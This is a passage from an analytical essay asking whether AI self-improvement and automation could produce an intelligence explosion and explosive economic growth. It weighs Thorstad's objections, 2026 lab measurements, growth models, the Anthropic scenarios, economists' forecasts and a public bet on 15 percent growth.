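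He illustrates this with a scenario from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Machines take over the research that doubles the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two years, but then the machines think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. After four years, speed is infinite. But suppose no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 45 months, and after that speed doubles every three months, or increases 16-fold a year.

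A minimum generation time therefore removes the singularity but still allows extremely rapid progress. Ord thinks growth could plausibly accelerate for a period, then become exponential at a much faster rate than today's, and finally level off. We could not infer how long each phase would last from a few years of rising growth rates. If AI improved by 10 percent one month and 20 percent the next, and the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, growth would be faster than exponential but would never become infinite.

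### Thorstad's five objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions behind the singularity have too little support. He disputes the strong claim that self-improving machines will keep accelerating until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He gives five reasons for doubt, each of which we can compare with later evidence.

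Thorstad begins by arguing that anyone who predicts explosive growth needs strong evidence, because very few things grow explosively for long. He found little such evidence. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, had argued that a small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to an enormous difference in what they could design. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, and that many people as intelligent as Turing designed no computers. He also considers Nick Bostrom's examples of improvements that might come quickly, such as training on larger collections of text. He finds them plausible but does not think they show sustained acceleration. The evidence is better now, because METR's time horizons have doubled faster since 2023 than they did before. However, this acceleration covers only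 a few years and a narrow set of tasks, and growing spending explains part of it.

Thorstad's next reason is that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. He expects AI research to follow the same pattern, because the difficulty comes from the problems and not from who works on them. He is probably right, but this is weaker evidence against an explosion than he suggests. Ideas also get harder to find in the r = 1.2 column of the table above, where progress accelerates because the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty. His argument requires r to be below 1, which the estimates do not show.

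The argument about bottlenecks has held up best. If nine tenths of a process becomes instant, the remaining tenth still limits the speed-up to tenfold. In 2026, AI agents were very uneven at research, and people still did much of the work. But a tenfold speed-up of AI research would be an enormous change.

Thorstad also expected heat, cost and the size of atoms to end Moore's law soon. The price of computation has kept falling, though by different means than before. More importantly, a loop that works through better software doesn't need better chips, and r is calculated for a fixed number of chips. Software must have limits too, but nobody knows how far away they are.

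His last objection is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. He challenged defenders of the singularity to name a measure of performance that had grown exponentially. METR published one, the time horizon, the following year. It has grown about sevenfold a year since 2023, faster than the computing power used in training, which had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Ord shows why neither the linear gains nor the exponential growth in time horizon settles the dispute. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithms of playing strength, so when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a given opponent rise exponentially.

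Thorstad was right that the arguments available to him did not justify confidence in an intelligence explosion, but his objections don't justify confidence that one won't happen, because none shows that r is below 1.

### What AI companies measured in 2026

The leading companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate. Dunya News reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) that AI took some part in more than 90 percent of the research.

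If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the rest would raise that figure, but time spent checking its work would lower it. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast.

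The estimate also gives a rough check on Tadepalli's figure for capability. At METR's recent pace, his assumptions imply that the share of work left to people falls by about 70 percent in six months. At Anthropic, the share that people led fell by only about a quarter. Using that slower fall in his formula gives a capability r of about 0.8 instead of 3.45. This is probably too low, since Claude may be able to do work that Anthropic doesn't yet let it lead, and the share Claude led rose from almost nothing. But it suggests that capability may be as much of an obstacle as efficiency.

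OpenAI estimates that in October, agents working without help finished 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the rate in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs models for users.

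These rates show that agents are improving rapidly at the kind of work researchers give them. The rates are hard to compare over time, though, because researchers may hand over more difficult work as agents improve. They also leave out the work researchers never delegate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that overall progress probably won't keep up with its figures for agents. Computing costs are also already high. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers' agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day, which would come to almost $6 million over 250 working days.

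A more direct sign of acceleration would be better models arriving sooner. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks the rapid succession of Claude models in early 2026 could mark an acceleration. But he notes that the most striking of them, Mythos, was a single case and may have owed its abilities to an unusually large increase in training computation. To estimate r from such progress, economists would have to separate the effect of better software from that of more chips, and companies publish too little about either. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that reaching that point was not inevitable.

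### Why mathematics may be a special case

AI improved very quickly at mathematics in 2026, as the FrontierMath scores described earlier show. Cunningham and colleagues think a lasting acceleration is more likely in fields where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics, games and software, than across AI's abilities as a whole.

Success in mathematics is weak evidence about the loop, because solving a mathematical problem does not usually make the next AI system better. Mathematics also lacks most of the obstacles that slow other research, such as the need for laboratories or large training runs. Computers can check a proof written in a formal language, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts and keep one that works. Developers can also use these checks to train the system. Ord doubts that AI will improve as much in fields where computers cannot score the answers.

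Some AI research resembles mathematics in that results can be checked quickly. An agent trying to speed up a program, for example, can test each version in minutes. But finding out whether a new design works in a very large model can take weeks and many chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most with the parts that are quick to check and need little computing, and to cause spurts of progress that then run out. Suppose a model's computing costs come equally from two processes, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cuts the cost of that one to zero, the total cost falls by half and then stops falling.

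## Would more capable machines make the whole economy grow explosively?

Even if AI keeps improving quickly, the economy as a whole may not keep pace, because almost everything people buy also takes land, energy, equipment and somebody's time. Economists mostly accept that machines able to replace people could, in theory, push growth in world output past 30 percent a year, the threshold for explosive growth. They disagree about whether machines will replace enough human work quickly enough for that to happen.

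### Workers that money can buy

Investment can turn this year's output into more factories, power stations and computers, but it can't quickly produce more trained adults. If machines could do people's jobs, investment could also add machine workers, who would produce more output to invest. Tom Davidson made this argument in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, and tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

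Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put numbers on the loop. If machines do all the work, then

output = A × K^β

where A is technology and K is the stock of machines, including AI workers. If a second identical factory with an identical machine staff doubles output, β is 1. If something else runs short, such as land, β is lower. Technology comes from research. With r at about 0.32, as Bloom's figures imply for the whole American economy, doubling research effort eventually raises technology by only 25 percent.

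Suppose β is 0.8 and a society doubles both its machines and its research. The extra machines multiply output by 1.74 and the better technology multiplies it by 1.25, so output rises 2.17-fold. Because output has more than doubled, the society can expand both by more next time, and growth accelerates. With β at 0.6, output rises only 1.89-fold and growth slows down. Growth accelerates when β and r add up to more than 1, which here means a β above 0.68. An explosion is therefore possible even if ideas are very hard to find, as long as machines can do nearly everything else.

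Growth could be explosive for a while even if technology stood still. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* explains that when output rises in proportion to capital, adding machines never brings diminishing returns. The growth rate then depends on what an AI worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that matching a human brain takes 10^15 calculations a second, which cost about $15,000 per worker at 2023 prices. If society invests a fifth of its output, their model grows by 30 percent a year when an AI worker costs no more than about $15,000, so their estimate barely meets the threshold. Some estimates of the brain's computing power are ten times higher, which would make AI workers too expensive for explosive growth. But the price of computation was halving about every two and a half years, a pace that would close a tenfold gap in about eight years. The $15,000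 also excludes the robot bodies that many jobs would need.

### Nine objections and their odds

Erdil and Besiroglu went through nine objections and judged how likely each one was to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or equipment runs short | 10–33% |
| Machines take over the remaining tasks slowly | 10–33% |
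| AI is too unreliable or hard to control to use widely | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research turns out harder than expected | 1–10% |
| Customers prefer to deal with people | 1–10% |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | 1–10% |
| Physics sets a ceiling | 1–10% |

They expect the incentives to use AI to be so strong that regulation would only partly work, much as arms control has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. They also cite England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got both out of the country, and by the 1840s the government had given up. The comparison isn't very close, because England was trying to keep its machines from other countries, whereas a country that restricts AI in its own hospitals and courts only has to enforce its own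 laws.

Shortages of land or energy look less serious, since towns and cities cover only about 1.5 percent of the world's habitable land and energy use is far below its physical limits. The speed at which companies can build things is harder to dismiss as a limit. China grew by about 10 percent a year while it was catching up with richer countries, and by about 15 percent in its best year. Explosive growth would require the whole world to grow twice as fast as China did in that best year, with no richer country to copy from.

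The objections are more serious together than they look one by one. If each of the upper five has a 20 percent chance of preventing an explosion, each of the lower four has a 5 percent chance, and all are independent, then the chance that none of them does is about 27 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu think the chance of an explosion is higher because the objections are correlated. In their view, if very capable AI can get around one bottleneck, it can probably get around others. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do most or all work, and that any estimate below 20 percent is unreasonably low.

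### How weak links hold back the rest

Much of this dispute is about weak links, the inputs that are hard to replace and therefore limit the whole. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At 0.5, replacement is possible but difficult, and if output starts at 1 the arithmetic is simple:

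output = 1 / (s/x + 1 − s)

Here s is the share of costs spent on the input that is about to become plentiful, and x is the factor by which its supply grows. If the supply is unlimited, s/x falls to zero. An input that made up 5 percent of costs then raises output to 1/0.95 times its earlier level, a gain of about 5 percent. At 30 percent of costs, the gain is about 43 percent.

| Share of costs | Supply doubles | Supply rises tenfold | Supply is unlimited |
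|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +3% | +5% | +5% |
| 30% | +18% | +37% | +43% |
| 60% | +43% | +117% | +150% |
| 90% | +82% | +426% | +900% |

In the upper rows, most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase. As the input gets cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their money on it, so further improvement matters less. In the 30 percent row, its share of costs has fallen to 4 percent by the time supply has risen tenfold. The gain also happens only once, so a 43 percent gain spread over ten years adds 3.6 percentage points a year to growth during that decade and nothing afterward.

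Software may be an example. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. If the full 180 percent applies, the formula fits when writing code makes up about 36 percent of the cost of a release. Even unlimited free code would then raise releases by only 56 percent, because somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. Alternatively, much of the extra code may not have been worth releasing.

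The bottom row of the table shows why some people expect explosive growth despite weak links. If machines take over 90 percent of the work, output rises tenfold even if everyone stays in their old job. If the people whose work was automated move into the remaining 10 percent, output rises tenfold again, to 100 times its starting level. At 30 percent growth a year, a hundredfold rise takes about eighteen years, so partial automation could produce explosive growth if it happened quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate an eightfold rise even when a quarter of tasks still need people and the elasticity is only a third.

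These calculations assume an unlimited supply of machine labour, which the world is far from having. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all existing computers together could run at most 100 million simulated workers. The calculations also use elasticities from studies of how machines and people replace each other today, and most of those estimates fall between 0.45 and 0.87. Nobody has measured the elasticity in an economy where people do only the tasks that machines find hardest.

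The speed of automation matters as much as the share of work automated. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a simulation in which growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has taken over just 30 percent of tasks, though exceeding 30 percent a year requires 50 to 70 percent. The speed of automation reconciles this with the table. With an elasticity of 0.5, and with people moving into the remaining work, automating 30 percent of tasks eventually doubles output. If that happens within four years, growth averages about 20 percent a year. If it takes forty years, it adds less than 2 percentage points to annual growth, which few people would call explosive.

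### Past automation and Nordhaus's tests

Machines have been taking over human work for two centuries without causing explosive growth. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimated what AI might do using a model fitted to several decades of automation. In the model, described in Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), AI does a growing share of tasks, including inventing new ideas. Over those decades, machines improved far faster than people and did more and more of the work, but growth was limited by the tasks people still did, which improved more slowly. Jones and Tonetti expect such tasks to restrain growth from AI too.

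Their simulations still cover nearly the whole range of opinion. Growth passes 20 percent and rises toward infinity under some assumptions, and continues as before under others. The historical record can't show which assumptions are right, because people were still doing the hardest tasks throughout it.

Nordhaus suggested looking for early signs in ordinary statistics. If cheap computing were about to take over from labour, productivity growth should be rising, companies should be spending more of their money on information technology, and a growing share of income should be going to the owners of capital. When Nordhaus checked in 2015, most of his tests found no sign of this, and the trends that pointed the right way were so slow that explosive growth would still be about a century away.

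American productivity is still not growing explosively. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) reports that output per hour grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 but by only 1.6 percent a year since. Total output grew at an annual rate of 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026).

Investment now easily passes the test. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) cites an estimate that spending on AI equipment and buildings added 1.39 percentage points to American growth over the year to September 2026. Other countries have benefited too, with Asian hardware makers gaining most, according to Stan's *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%* (2026).

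But building data centres raises output whether or not anyone later finds a profitable use for them, so the added output is evidence of what investors expect. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) suggests that the spending may pay off only if productivity nearly triples.

Measurement may explain part of the missing productivity. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) points out that companies often record the cost of training a model as a day-to-day expense, although the model may be useful for years. GDP can therefore overstate what AI adds now, because it counts all the construction, and miss the wider benefits. The gains may also be delayed. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, argues that they will not appear until companies stop using AI to cut costs and start building new things with it.

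Even a large boost to productivity growth might be temporary. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with three earlier inventions. The light bulb raised output per hour while people were adopting it, and then its effect on growth faded. The effects of the dynamo and the microscope lasted longer, because the dynamo led to many other inventions and the microscope improved research. AI has some features of all three, but the productivity figures so far would be ordinary for an invention like the light bulb.

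### The forecasts of 2026

Anthropic published the most detailed forecasts of the year in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), by Korinek and Jones, two economists who had long studied explosive growth, and three colleagues. The paper models the American economy up to 2030 in three scenarios. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) gives the results in dollars, and the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the assumptions.

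| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of cases in which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Growth rate by 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Output in January 2030 | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Gain compared with no AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |

Growth in the extreme scenario averages about 9 percent a year over the four years and reaches 15 percent only at the end. Higher productivity accounts for 13 percentage points of the 32 percent gain. Since fewer people have jobs in this scenario, the rest has to come from extra capital, such as chips and buildings. The team also surveyed American adults, whose median answers matched the substantial scenario.

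Small changes in the assumptions matter because the model multiplies them together. The MIT Stone Center shows this by comparing two 2024 estimates that used the same formula. Daron Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect 20 percent of the economy, would be profitable to use in 23 percent of those cases, and would cut costs by 27 percent. Multiplying these by labour's share of the value gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used 60, 50 and 40 percent for the same assumptions and got 6.8 percent, about ten times as much, although no single assumption differed by more than a factor of three. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) also estimates the gain by analogy with past technological revolutions, at 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year.

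Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think that growth above 10 percent a year in rich countries is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, and that 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline, although they say an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way. They advise people to think first about how rich a country will be. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, which would already be extraordinary for the United States. One that grows by 16.6 percent a year becomes ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

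Moll and Imas think double-digit growth requires five conditions. First, automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy. Second, people have to keep spending heavily on what machines make, instead of shifting to care, companionship or land that machines can't supply. Third, somebody has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. Fourth, AI-assisted cyberattacks must not destroy too much value. Fifth, AI has to speed up research enormously. The research condition may not be necessary, since growth exceeds 30 percent in Erdil and Besiroglu's model with no technical progress at all, but fast automation and continued spending on what machines make do seem necessary.

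The condition about buyers is a problem for the extreme scenario. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, points out that in the Anthropic paper labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent while output rises by a third, which leaves total wages almost exactly where they would have been without AI. Nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital, who would have to spend or invest it for the forecast to come true. *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) criticises economic studies of AI for nearly always starting from what it could produce and rarely examining what people would want from it.

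Most other forecasts fall into two groups. The economist Tom Cunningham has collected predictions for 2025 to 2035. According to Asterisk, almost all economists expect AI to affect growth by less than 3 percent a year, while people close to the AI industry expect far more. The examples below come from Moll and Imas and from EconoTimes.

| Forecaster | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Gad Levanon, economist | 3–4%, without a recession | To 2031 |
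| Moll and Imas, economists | 4–5% as a baseline | Next 10–15 years |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–15% | No date |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, AI writer and investor | 30% or more | The decade ahead |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher | "economic doublings" | The 2030s |

Moll and Imas take the last of these to mean growth of 100 percent a year, but two doublings in the decade would need only 15 percent a year. Elon Musk endorsed Douglas's prediction in August, but six weeks later he posted his own guess that growth in 2027 would be a little over 3.3 percent.

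### A bet on 15 percent

Some people who disagree about explosive growth have bet money on it. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which the bettors agreed in August. The optimists win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American output per person, after inflation, is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. Measuring from the peak means that a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. The bettors will divide output by the number of humans even if statisticians start including AI systems in the population.

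The philosopher William MacAskill has staked $10,000 on explosive growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen have staked $25,000 each. Benjamin Moll has staked $40,000 against it, and Andrew Ho $200,000. EconoTimes later reported a larger stake for Moll, $80,000 against $20,000. It also named the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel among the optimists and Robin Hanson among the doubters, so the bet may have grown since August. Hanson's position is consistent with his own forecast of a new growth mode, because that forecast allows much more time for it to arrive.

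Odds of four to one correspond to a 20 percent chance, but they measure the bettors' beliefs only roughly. If the optimists win, they collect in a country that has just become much richer, where $100,000 matters less to them. They should therefore want better odds than their beliefs alone would justify, so accepting four to one suggests they put the chance well above 20 percent. The doubters are in the opposite position, since they would pay when they could probably best afford to. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but regards the disagreement as genuine.

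The threshold for explosive growth is high even compared with Anthropic's extreme scenario. Total output grows by 15.4 percent in that scenario, which would be almost exactly at the threshold after allowing for population growth.

### Why the two camps don't converge

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to bring such camps together in 2022. It recruited 80 AI experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, and asked them to estimate the chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median expert said 25 percent and the median superforecaster said 5 percent. Participants then read each other's arguments and could earn rewards for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the experts' median was still 25 percent and the superforecasters' median had dropped to 2.5 percent.

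The institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed about AI. Each spent 20 to 80 hours on the project over two months and had to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts didn't converge either.

The Asterisk essay, by a sceptic who has debated the question for years, attributes the disagreement to weak arguments on both sides. These arguments should not move anyone very far, so people stay close to where they began. For example, suppose both groups hear an argument that they agree is twice as likely to be available if explosive growth is coming as if it is not. The superforecasters should go from 5 percent to about 10, and the experts from 25 percent to 40, which widens the gap between them from 20 percentage points to about 30. To reach even odds, the experts would need evidence that is three times as likely if explosive growth is coming, and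 the superforecasters would need evidence that is 19 times as likely.

The two groups may also have answered somewhat different questions. Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds of explosive growth if AI can do nearly all work. Someone who accepted their lowest reasonable figure of 20 percent, but saw only a one-in-eight chance of such AI, would also arrive at 2.5 percent. Such a low chance was easier to defend in 2022 than it is now. Moll and Imas accept rapid progress in AI but still doubt that it will bring explosive growth, so much of the argument has moved from AI's capabilities to their economic effects.

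Moll and Imas suspect that insiders generalise from their own surroundings. Machines already write much of the code in AI companies, so insiders can easily imagine the same thing happening in a hospital or on a building site. Moll and Imas also mention wishful thinking and the appeal of elegant growth equations. These could explain an error, but they don't show that the insiders are wrong. Economists may also be generalising from what they know, since most of them have spent their careers studying countries where growth stayed close to 2 percent through the arrival of the computer, the internet and the smartphone. Growth last rose many times over during the Industrial Revolution, which the economists of the time did not foresee.
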